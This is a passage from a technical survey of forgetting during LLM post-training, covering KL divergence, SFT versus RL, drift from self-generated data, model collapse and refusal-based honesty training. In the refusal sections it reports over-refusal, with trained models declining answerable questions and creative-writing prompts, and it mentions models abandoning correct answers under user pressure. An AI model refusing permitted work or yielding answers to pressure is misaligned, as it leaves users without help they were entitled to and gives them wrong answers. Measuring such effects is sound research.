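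But most of the correlation within tasks comes from the difference between RL, which has small distances and small losses, and SFT. KL is much worse at ranking the SFT runs by how much they forget. In four of the list's six comparisons between SFT on the larger model's answers and SFT on the original model's own answers, the model further from the original forgot less.

### A theory of old and new behaviour

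Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn the picture of two behaviours into a theorem. Their model produces old behaviour with probability $\beta$ and new behaviour otherwise:

$$q_\beta = \beta\, p_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\, p_{\text{new}}$$

It already has perfect copies of both, so training only has to set $\beta$. SFT minimises the KL divergence from the training data to the model, and the data contains only new behaviour. If the two behaviours never produce the same output, the divergence is

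$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, q_\beta) = \ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

This is 1.39 nats when $\beta$ is 0.75, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and zero only when $\beta$ is zero. Any probability the model assigns to old behaviour makes the training examples less likely, so training removes it. When the old and new behaviours overlap, this effect is weaker because some new examples look like old behaviour, but the training loss is still lowest when $\beta$ is zero. This holds for any two different distributions, though the more precise bounds on the overlap assume bell curves of the same shape.

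Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call this divergence forward KL. Shenfeld and colleagues use the same name for KL(old‖new), which compares the fine-tuned model with the original model rather than with the training data.

For RL, the theory uses the divergence in the opposite direction, from the model to a target distribution. In this theory RL keeps the old behaviour, but the comparison with SFT is uneven because RL's target already contains some of that behaviour. The paper also shows that SFT keeps the old behaviour if the training data includes some of it. The result therefore depends at least as much on what the target includes as on the direction of the divergence.

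A target of this kind corresponds to RL with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, and Chen and colleagues found that it usually made little difference. The theory therefore explains the loss of old behaviour under SFT better than it explains why RL without a penalty preserves that behaviour.

The theory also leaves out prompts, so it does not describe how a change in behaviour on some prompts spreads to others through shared weights. A real model can give new answers to questions about meals and keep its old answers to questions about history. The theory applies most directly when old and new behaviour conflict on the same prompts.

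### On-policy data without a benefit

Who writes the answers is only one of the differences between SFT and RL, so Piskorz and colleagues tried to isolate its effect. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match a larger teacher's token probabilities, on text written either by the teacher or by the student as it learned. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, average performance on seven older benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, with little difference between teacher-written and student-written text.

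This may still be compatible with the earlier results. Both versions of the student were trained to match the same teacher, whereas in RL the model's own answers determine what it learns next. On-policy data may therefore help mainly by keeping the training target close to the original model. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that SFT on answers saved from an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL itself.

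Still, the learning rate may explain part of the gap between SFT and RL. Shenfeld and colleagues tried no SFT learning rate below $10^{-5}$ for their language models, and lower rates might have narrowed the gap. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting when a model trained on its own saved answers, but the model then failed to match RL on the new task, even with more epochs.

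RL can also cause a lot of forgetting. Both RL and SFT caused severe forgetting when Luo, Wang and colleagues trained models that process images and text on a series of recent reasoning tasks. In *CFA* (2026), one such model lost at most 2.2% on any older benchmark when it learned a navigation task through RL, but its largest losses were between 25.0% and 38.9% when it learned to answer medical questions or solve visual puzzles.

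### Using KL as a preservation metric

KL can detect changes that accuracy misses. Suppose a question has two options, and the probability of the correct one falls from 0.99 to 0.60. A model that always gives its most likely answer still gets the question right, but KL(old‖new) is 0.46 nats. A team can also track KL during training without labels or a judge. Measuring it requires both models' token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for closed models.

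A fine-tuned model can stay very close to the original and still answer differently. If the probability of the correct option on a two-option question falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the divergence is only 0.0008 nats, but the model now gives the wrong option the higher probability. Averaging over prompts can also hide damage. An average of 0.1 nats could mean a small change on every prompt, or a change of 10 nats on 1% of the prompts and none on the rest.

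A single distance measured on the training data also cannot predict how much each ability will change. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on invented news articles. The model's score fell by 25.4 points on difficult mathematics and 14.9 points on IFEval, but rose by 0.9 points on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The abilities that declined most were generally those that had improved most during the original post-training.

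Padmanabhan and colleagues also compared several training methods by their average KL per token on the training data. The correlation between KL and forgetting on mathematics and IFEval ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 for the news articles and from −0.55 to 0.39 for biomedical documents. Each correlation was calculated from only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The results therefore do not refute *RL's Razor*, but they give little support for a general law relating KL to forgetting.

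Other measures of distance may have the same problem. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, compared two versions of a small Qwen model whose outputs had moved almost equally far from the original's. One kept 82.6% of the original's scores on two benchmarks, and the other kept 95.2%. Nie calculated distance using features of the words in the output rather than KL, so this is only indirect evidence about KL.

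KL is most useful for comparing runs that share the same original model, new task and prompts. An unusually large distance is a good reason to test a model more thoroughly, especially if it appears on old-task prompts or general text. The tests are still needed when the distance is small, and a threshold chosen for one task should not be used for another. It is also impossible to tell from the distance between outputs whether an ability is lost or only suppressed, since the outputs may be the same in both cases.

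## Why training on a model's own outputs can still damage it

*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, describes a model that got worse when trained on its own answers. This is surprising because answers sampled at temperature 1 follow the probabilities the model already assigns, so on average there is nothing to learn from them. The result suggests that staying close to the original model does not prevent all forgetting.

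### Qwen3-32B on its own answers

Qwen3-32B's IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate when the model was fine-tuned on its own answers. The prompts came from Tulu 3, a broad collection of chat and instruction-following requests, and the answers were sampled at temperature 1.0 and used without editing or filtering. When the learning rate declined steadily to zero, the score stopped falling but didn't recover. The smaller Qwen3-8B's IFEval score also fell from its original 85% after the model was trained only on its own chat answers.

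Thinking Machines offers a possible explanation. Any finite batch of a model's answers differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so training on it changes the weights. The saved answers are then off-policy, meaning that they came from a different version of the model than the one being trained, and errors build up as they do in training on text from another source.

### How far chance alone can move a model

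The calculation below is an original, simplified analysis that tests this explanation. It is not a published result.

Suppose a model opens half its replies with a greeting. A batch of 100 replies contains 50 greetings on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If a batch happens to contain 55, training on it makes greetings slightly more likely. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, show that such pushes average out to zero at the start of training:

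$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\left[\nabla \log p(v)\right] = \sum_v \nabla p(v) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Here $v$ is a sampled token, $p$ gives the model's probabilities, and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum cannot change.

The gradient of a single batch is rarely zero, however. For one sample, its covariance is the Fisher information $F$, a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its weights. Averaging over $B$ independent samples reduces the covariance to $F/B$. The same matrix gives the KL divergence that a small change in the weights, $\Delta$, produces:

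$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

In plain gradient descent, $\Delta$ is the batch gradient times the learning rate $\eta$, with the sign reversed. Suppose for simplicity that $F$ equals 1 in each of $d$ independent directions and zero in all others. The expected divergence after one step is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] \approx \frac{\eta^2 d}{2B}$$

The model therefore changes by chance alone, and it changes more when the learning rate is high, the batch is small or many directions affect the output.

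What happens next depends on which model writes the following batches. If they are always fresh samples from the original model, the expected loss is lowest at the original weights. Once the model has drifted, new batches pull it back on average. For a small learning rate, the noise and the pull balance at

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] \approx \frac{\eta d}{4B}$$

If the model instead trains on samples from its current self at every step, the updates have no tendency to return it to the original, and its expected divergence from the original grows by about $\eta^2 d/2B$ per step.

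This supports the first half of the explanation from Thinking Machines but counts against the second. Answers from the original model become off-policy as the weights move, but they still show what the original would have written, so training on them tends to undo the drift. Errors could still build up in long answers, because after an early mistake the drifted model may have to continue from text unlike anything in its training data, where the training does little to bring it back towards the original.

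A team usually saves a fixed set of answers, though, and may train on it more than once. The weights that fit a fixed set best are not the original ones. If 55 of 100 saved replies contain a greeting, the best fit is a probability of 55%, which lies 0.005 nats from the original 50%. More generally, when the number of independent samples $N$ is large compared with $d$, the best fit has an expected divergence of

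$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] \approx \frac{d}{2N}$$

The greeting has one adjustable probability, so the formula gives 1/200, or 0.005. With 10,000 saved answers and 2,000 effective parameters, it gives 0.1 nats per answer. The effective number of parameters is hard to estimate for a language model, but it may be far smaller than the number of weights, because many changes to the weights hardly affect the output. However, a model with billions of weights may be able to memorise all 10,000 answers. If it can, the formula fails and the best fit can be much further from the original model.

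Every answer is new to the model during the first epoch, but later epochs increasingly fit the random peculiarities of the saved answers. This might also explain why a declining learning rate stopped the fall in IFEval scores without reversing it. The noise decreases as the rate declines, but the model may settle near the best fit to the saved answers, or the updates may become too small to undo the loss in time.

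Most language-model training uses Adam, which makes the noise matter more. In plain gradient descent, a tiny gradient causes a tiny update. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient, so a weight that receives only weak noise moves about as far as one that receives strong noise. These random moves partly cancel but still add up, as in the slow loss of representations that Luo, Lee and colleagues measured. Larger batches also help less with Adam. In the simplified model, quadrupling the batch size cuts the balance level of KL to a quarter under plain gradient descent, but only to a half under Adam.

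All of this assumes that the samples are independent. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) shows that vLLM, a common piece of serving software, can break this assumption. If a team gives it one random seed for a whole batch, it uses the same random numbers for every prompt. In five models that had received no further training, between 6% and 9% of the samples then opened with the same three words as another sample. With a separate seed for each prompt, the figure was at most 0.3%. Each sample still comes from the model's own distribution, so the expected gradient is still zero, but the gradient from 100 linked samples is noisier than that from 100 independent ones.

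### How strict tests magnify a small drift

A small drift can cause a large fall in the score if an answer has to meet every requirement to count as correct. Suppose a prompt sets ten constraints and the model meets each with probability 0.98, independently of the others. It meets all ten 82% of the time. If the probability per constraint falls to 0.96, it meets all ten only 66% of the time. The score drops by about 15 points, although the divergence is only about 0.006 nats per constraint.

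IFEval prompts typically contain one to three constraints, and with three the same change lowers the pass rate only from 94% to 88%. But the model can have many chances to break a single constraint. If a prompt forbids commas, one comma anywhere in a long answer breaks the constraint. On a multiple-choice question, a small drift changes the model's answer only if its top two options were almost tied.

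Chance could therefore produce a visible loss on IFEval, but this argument doesn't establish that it did so in Qwen3-32B, because the size of the effect depends on $F$ and $d$.

### Altered samples

Many teams change how they sample or which answers they keep, and the expected gradient is then no longer zero. Suppose each answer $y$ receives a weight $w(y)$ in training, such as 1 if the team keeps it and 0 if not. On average, the first update moves the weights in the direction

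$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[w(y)\,\nabla \log p(y)\right] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[w(y)\right]$$

This is the update that RL would make with $w$ as the reward. With plain samples, every answer has a weight of 1, so the average reward cannot rise and the expected update is zero. A team can unintentionally train a model to be brief by dropping answers that exceed a length limit, because the update then favours shorter ones. Averaging the loss within each answer has a similar effect, because each token in a short answer then counts for more.

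Changing the temperature also changes what the model learns. So does top-p sampling, which keeps only the likeliest tokens, as many as it takes to reach a total probability of $p$. Here is what each setting does to a choice between three tokens:

| Sampling | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
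| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 |

If the model learned the second row exactly and the team sampled from it again at temperature 0.5, A's probability would rise above 0.99. With top-p sampling, C never appears in the training data. Zhang and colleagues show that training keeps lowering the logit of such a token as long as the token has any probability.

These changes can also improve a model. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-Instruct write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, sampling at a temperature of 1.6 and excluding unlikely tokens. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions without checking whether they were correct, and its score on the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. They suggest that the training removes unlikely tokens where only one continuation works and evens out the probabilities where several do.

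A stress test raised the sampling temperature to 2.0 and used no truncation. About 62% of the answers contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. The model trained on these answers still reached 48.1%, so sample quality can't fully explain whether self-training helps or hurts.

The effect on other abilities depended on the model. In the two Qwen models with 30 billion weights, scores on mathematics, general knowledge and other programming tests changed by no more than about two points. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell commands. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the AIME, often because it wrote a block of code when the answer should have been a number. Every training prompt was a programming problem, so the data included no examples of questions that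 should be answered without code.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) treats degradation from self-generated data as inevitable because it defines any resulting change in the model's predictions as forgetting. That definition also counts the 13-point gain in programming as forgetting, so it doesn't show whether a model has become less capable.

Another common alteration is to sample answers with an instruction in the prompt and then leave the instruction out during training. Some methods do this on purpose, to teach a model what it could do with extra information. Suppose a model always talks like a pirate when the system prompt includes an instruction to do so, but otherwise does so only once in a million replies. Training it on pirate replies without the instruction starts from a divergence of at least ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, per reply. The researchers who trained Qwen and Llama students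 on other models' chat answers also tried this and found little or no damage, except on IFEval, where the pirate style itself breaks some of the constraints. A large change in a model's probabilities can leave its reasoning intact if the change is mostly in style.

### Keeping only the correct answers

Discarding a model's wrong answers moves the training data further from the model when its success rate is lower. By the formula from the earlier example with correct answers A and B, the distance is 0.11 nats at a success rate of 90% and 4.6 nats at 1%. Filtering also changes the mix of problems. If a team samples five answers per problem and keeps all the correct ones, an easy problem may supply five examples and a hard one none.

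Chen and colleagues trained models this way for two epochs and measured the effect on other tasks. For their two smaller models, the average losses on those tasks, in percentage points, were:

| Model and new task | Own correct answers | Llama 70B's correct answers | RL (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
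| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

In half of these comparisons, training a model on its own answers damaged it more than training it on a much larger model's answers. But no run used unfiltered answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the filter from the drift that any fixed set of samples causes. The learning rate for these two models was also high, at $10^{-4}$, ten times the rate Tang and colleagues used for their nutrition models.

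Resampling at the start of each epoch avoided most of the forgetting, and the calculation above suggests why. As the model improves, the filter rejects fewer of its answers. Once almost all of them are correct, the data is close to a plain sample, and the expected gradient approaches zero. A fixed set keeps pushing the model towards the same few answers even after it has learned to solve the problems. Reusing old answers helps when they are plain samples, because they pull the model back to the original, but filtered answers pull it towards the filtered set.

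Other experiments suggest that filtering helps. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had Qwen3-4B write up to eight solutions to each problem and then check them. In separate checks, the model guessed the question from the solution and compared it with the real one, looked for factual errors, and judged whether the answer was correct. In the strictest setting, it repeated each check five times, and a solution had to pass every time. Training on the solutions that passed raised the average score by 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. Training on unfiltered solutions left the model below its starting score on both programming tests.

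However, Lee and Liang sampled the unfiltered solutions at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, which make likely tokens even more likely than they are in the model's plain output. Zhang and colleagues improved a related Qwen model by training it on unfiltered data sampled at a temperature of 1.6. Temperature probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since their Llama model also improved with training data sampled at 0.8.

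*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a larger gap for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, averaged 0.205 across several benchmarks after training on unfiltered records of its own work, and 0.421 after training on filtered ones. After the unfiltered training, it scored zero on one benchmark. Random drift seems unlikely to have caused such a collapse. Failed attempts often contain long runs of unproductive steps, and training on a fixed set of them may have made those steps more likely.

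These findings are compatible with the losses Chen and colleagues saw. *Self-Verified Distillation* tested only mathematics, science and programming, the same subjects as its training problems, whereas Chen and colleagues looked for damage in other areas. A filter selects only for what it checks, so it doesn't protect conversation, refusals or other languages unless the training prompts and the checks cover them.

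### Repeated generations

Damage can accumulate when each generation of a model trains on text from the one before. *Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys this research, traces the current debate to Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They reported in 2024 that indiscriminate training on generated text made rare events vanish and narrowed a model's behaviour, and they called this process model collapse. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues had described a similar decline as "Model Autophagy Disorder". Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues later argued that even 0.1% of synthetic data could stop a model from improving as its training data grew.

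In the simplified analysis, each generation adds about $d/2N$ to the expected divergence from the original, and nothing corrects the error because the next samples come from the drifted model. Rare behaviour is especially easy to lose, because a set of samples may contain no example of it. A model that fits such a set perfectly would never show that behaviour again, and neither would its successors. Several theoretical studies have found that keeping the original data in the training set limits the damage. That data keeps pulling the model back towards the original.

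Liu and Han found that some rapid collapse comes from reusing the same random seed to generate the training data. In each generation, they had a small model continue 4,200 passages from Wikipedia, kept 2,100 of the results and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. When every prompt in every generation shared one seed, the share of unique four-word sequences in the output of one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, fell from 98% to 15% after three generations. With a separate seed for each prompt, it stayed above 99%.

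The shared seed gives certain tokens a favourable random draw at the same position in many unrelated samples. Training makes those tokens more likely, and in the next generation the same draw favours them again. After three generations, one phrase appeared in every sample. It still appeared in 46% of samples after Liu and Han switched to separate seeds, so the damage had also reached the weights. They found signs of the same sampling fault in the released data of a published study of model collapse, but did not determine how much it affected that study's conclusions.

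With separate seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly, as the theory predicts, but three became incoherent within three generations. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, produced long runs of symbols in 93% of its samples. Its share of unique sequences stayed near 100%, so a team that tracked only diversity would have missed the problem. Liu and Han also altered the models' output distributions by using top-p sampling and penalties on repeated words. Training on text with few repetitions and then applying the penalties again could push a model further from normal prose each generation, but nobody has tested whether this caused the incoherence.

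### A control run with almost no loss

The researchers who tried the pirate replies also trained each student on its own ordinary answers to the Alpaca chat prompts, and found little or no loss on mathematics, MMLU or IFEval. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) even finds that self-generated text can protect older abilities when a team trains on it alongside new data. Several differences could explain why Qwen3-32B fared worse:

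- The control used LoRA for most of its runs, which leaves fewer directions in which the model can drift. This would not guarantee safety, since Thinking Machines found that LoRA failed to preserve IFEval when Qwen3-8B learned from company documents.
- It tested only 200 questions per benchmark. At a score of 85%, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a loss of a few points could go unnoticed.
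- Alpaca consists mostly of simple requests. Tulu 3 contains many detailed instructions, so training on it is more likely to change the behaviour that IFEval tests.
- The students were mostly different models, and the number of updates or the learning rate may have been lower.

A direct test would be to train Qwen3-32B on the Tulu 3 prompts with different batch sizes, and with either a large supply of fresh answers or a small set that the model sees repeatedly. If chance causes the loss, larger batches and more fresh answers should reduce it. If the loss stays the same, a systematic cause is more likely, such as a length limit on the samples or a mismatch between the generation and training software.

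## Training a model on what it knows about itself

Self-knowledge data usually contains answers that the original model would rarely give, such as "I don't know" in place of a confident guess. Researchers have used it to teach models to admit when they don't know an answer, to predict their own behaviour and to report on their internal states. A team has to test a model before writing examples about its knowledge or behaviour, and the resulting labels can become false as training changes the model.

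### Labels that come from a test

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had a model answer every training question once. They used the reference answer as the target in all cases, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In a variant, they drew ten answers per question and measured how much they varied:

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the ten answers that gave answer $j$. Seven answers of "Paris" and three of "Lyon" give a value of 0.61, and ten identical answers give zero. The half of the questions with the highest values got the label "I am unsure". This labelling needs no reference answers, but if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the question gets the label "I am sure".

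An example of this kind contains the right answer, followed by a statement that the model is unsure of it. If the model learns the answer from the example, the statement becomes false. The models trained for only one epoch, which probably limited the problem.

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers from Llama 2 Chat 13B to each of 8,000 trivia questions. Their simplest method counted a question as known if at least one answer was right. It trained the model to give one of its own correct answers to known questions and to apologize for being unable to answer the rest. Another method, Multisample, used all ten samples as training examples but replaced the wrong answers with refusals. A question with four right answers therefore supplied four answers and six refusals, and a model that fit this data exactly would refuse that question six times out of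 ten.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) show in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* that both "known" and "unknown" labels can quickly go out of date. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 20 epochs on the identification codes of 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of biology, and tested it after every epoch. The original model knew 43 codes, about half of which were in the training set. It got 24 of the 43 wrong at least once during training. Of 379 codes that it had originally got wrong and was never trained on, it got 22 right at least once. These counts overstate lasting change, because a code that the model got wrong after one epoch and right after the next still counts as lost.

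### Separating refusals from errors

Refusal training adds a third possible outcome to the comparison of right and wrong answers. Suppose a team asks 1,000 questions before and after training:

| | Correct after | Refused after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 510 | 60 | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 260 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 550 | 320 | 130 | 1,000 |

Of the 600 questions that the original model answered correctly,

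$$\text{Retention} = \frac{510}{600} = 85\% \qquad \text{over-refusal} = \frac{60}{600} = 10\% \qquad \text{apparent loss} = \frac{30}{600} = 5\%$$

Accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, but the number of false answers falls from 400 to 130. The model gets 81% of the questions it still answers right. Reporting only this last figure makes the training look better than it was, because refusing more questions can raise the figure.

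Yang and colleagues call the 10% the over-conservativeness score. Their prudence score is the share of refusals among questions that the model failed to answer correctly both before and after training, here 260 out of 360, or 72%. The honesty score is the average of prudence and the share of known questions not refused:

$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.72 + (1 - 0.10)\right) \approx 81\%$$

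The honesty score can rise when a model gives more false answers. If training had turned the 60 needless refusals into wrong answers, over-conservativeness would be zero and honesty would rise to 86%. Accuracy would be 55% in both cases, so it would not reveal the difference. Yang and colleagues deliberately left forgetting out of the honesty score because they don't regard it as dishonesty, so a team that wants to preserve abilities needs the full table.

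The full table doesn't show why the model refused the 60 questions. To find out, the team can ask those questions again with an instruction to give a best guess. If 48 of the guesses are right, the model could still produce those answers but had been refusing to. The other 12 may be real losses. Added to the 30 wrong answers, they bring the apparent loss to 42 out of 600, or 7%, and the 48 refusals account for the other 8%.

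If the questions had four options, some of the 48 correct guesses would be luck. With the usual correction for guessing, the model knows only 44 of the 60 answers and guesses 4 of the other 16 correctly. The original model should also answer under the same instruction, because requiring a guess can change a model's answers. As with other elicitation tests, a wrong guess does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge.

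The 260 refusals that look like successes need the same check. If the trained model answers 20 of those questions correctly when it has to guess, those 20 refusals were appropriate for the original model but not for the trained one.

Refusals can also disappear when the prompt changes. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left this instruction out of every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions dropped to zero. That model was trained with RL, but the result is a reason to test any model trained to refuse both with and without the instruction.

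### General abilities after refusal training

The early methods reduced false answers with a modest loss of accuracy. On trivia questions like those in training, Multisample achieved a prudence score of 67.7%, but it also refused 15.9% of the questions the original model had answered correctly, and accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.9%. On a different set of questions, over-refusal reached 24.4%. Another method taught the model to state its confidence before answering. It kept accuracy at 73.3% on the trivia questions, with a prudence score of 58.9%. GPT-4 rated the original model's helpfulness on other requests at 8.62 out of 10 and the two trained models' at 8.56 and 8.61. These averages suggest no large change in helpfulness, but particular abilities may still have declined.

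Later work still uses the original model's answers as its reference point. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts test questions by whether the original model answered them correctly. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) instead builds its training labels from the model's internal beliefs, to reduce both needless refusals and false answers.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes the side effects in more detail. Its method, Recall Rewrite, edits ordinary training answers so that they contain only what the model being trained already knows. A stronger model splits each answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim, and the model being trained answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one. The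 stronger model then removes the unknown claims, or replaces the whole answer with a refusal if too little is left.

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 conversations, once with the ordinary answers and once with the rewritten ones:

| Test | Ordinary SFT | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies refused, out of 500 | 4 | 252 |
| Share of claims supported in the other biographies | 36.0% | 56.2% |
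| Number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.6 | 81.3 |
| IFEval | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 54.4 | 55.5 |

The average over the four general tests fell by only 0.9 points. Becker and colleagues read the individual answers and found that the model had refused 30 of the 541 IFEval prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. The two models did equally well on the remaining prompts. The drop on IFEval therefore came from refusals spreading to tasks that didn't warrant them, not from a weaker ability to follow instructions. The mathematics errors were ordinary reasoning mistakes.

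Becker and colleagues conclude that their method largely preserves general capabilities. Their comparison supports this only relative to ordinary SFT, because the table of general abilities has no scores for the base model. The model also stated only half as many supported facts in biographies.

The order of training can matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) combined training to refuse questions whose answers the model doesn't know with training to refuse harmful ones. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy, while the reverse order preserved both. The researchers tried different orders to find the model that kept the most ability, so the favourable result partly reflects selection.

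### Known and unknown facts as training data

Developers can also use the same kind of test to choose which facts to train on. Yang and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same 8,000 trivia questions as their simplest method, but with the reference answers in place of the refusals. The original model was unlikely to know the answers to about a quarter of these questions. On 1,000 separate questions that the original model answered perfectly, the comparison model's accuracy was 87.7%, compared with about 96% for the models trained to refuse.

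In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that as models learned new facts through SFT, they began to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They tested the model on each fact 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as "highly known" if the model always got it right and "unknown" if it never did, and discarded the rest.

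Kaplan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy on these rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model learned the question format. As it then learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%.

The 15-point fall is from the peak, not from the original model. The choice of baseline matters more in the test on 15,000 general instructions from Alpaca, where accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points below the original model.

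The number of errors depends on what the new facts are about, which it shouldn't if the errors occur because unknown facts teach a model to guess. Kaplan and colleagues taught models the countries of invented places. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The models learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, and the codes lowered it by no more than 4.

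Kaplan and colleagues therefore blame interference between similar representations. In their simplified model of memory, learning that a new place lies in Greece changes the score of country $y$ for an old place by

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k$ is the internal representation of a place, $u$ is the output direction of a country, and $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is large when the places have similar representations, so learning about Bergadena also pushes Milan towards Greece. A random code exerts the same push on a representation that has little in common with Milan's.

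A further test replaced parts of the invented names with code. With 10,000 new facts, the loss rose steadily with similarity to real cities, from 2.1 to 10.3 points. The measured similarity rose only from 0.45 to 0.71, so the theory predicts the order of the losses better than their size.

Interference does not rule out guessing as a cause of other false statements. Kaplan and colleagues looked only at facts the model used to know, while Becker and colleagues counted every unsupported claim, including claims about people the model had never known much about. In a controlled comparison, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims among the facts in the training answers and kept the number of refusals in the data at 302:

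| Known claims in training | Biographies refused, out of 500 | Share of claims supported in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Increasing the share of known claims in the training answers from none to half made almost no difference. This may be because the model can learn to refuse when it lacks knowledge only if the training answers follow that rule consistently. Answers full of unknown claims teach it to answer even when it lacks knowledge, despite refusals in other examples.

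Training a model on its own text doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because that text can contain guesses. Becker and colleagues also tested FLAME, an earlier method that replaces the reference answers to factual questions with the model's own. In biographies written by the model trained with FLAME, 34.0% of claims were supported, slightly less than with ordinary SFT.

A model can still lose facts it knows if training leaves them out. In the Gene Ontology experiment, the risk that the model would start getting a known code wrong was about ten times as high when the code was left out of the training set. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also tested for latent knowledge, defined as at least one right answer in 50 samples. In a second vocabulary, the model learned codes it had latent knowledge of after 2.9 epochs on average, and the others after 11.4. Latent knowledge did not detectably protect codes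 the model already gave correctly, but with only 43 such codes, the study could have missed a large effect.

### Training a model to predict its behaviour

Language models are poor at predicting their own behaviour without special training. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user pressured them. Across nine evaluations, the average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28.

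They then fine-tuned four models on their own measured behaviour. Each prompt showed several yes/no questions and asked how many times out of 100 the model would answer "yes" to questions like these. The target was the measured rate, such as 83. They scored the result by each model's acquiescence gap, which is how much more often it endorses a behaviour when endorsing it requires answering "yes" than when it requires answering "no". If the rates are 80% and 60%, the gap is 0.20.

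| Model | Correlation before training | Correlation after training | Change in the gap itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

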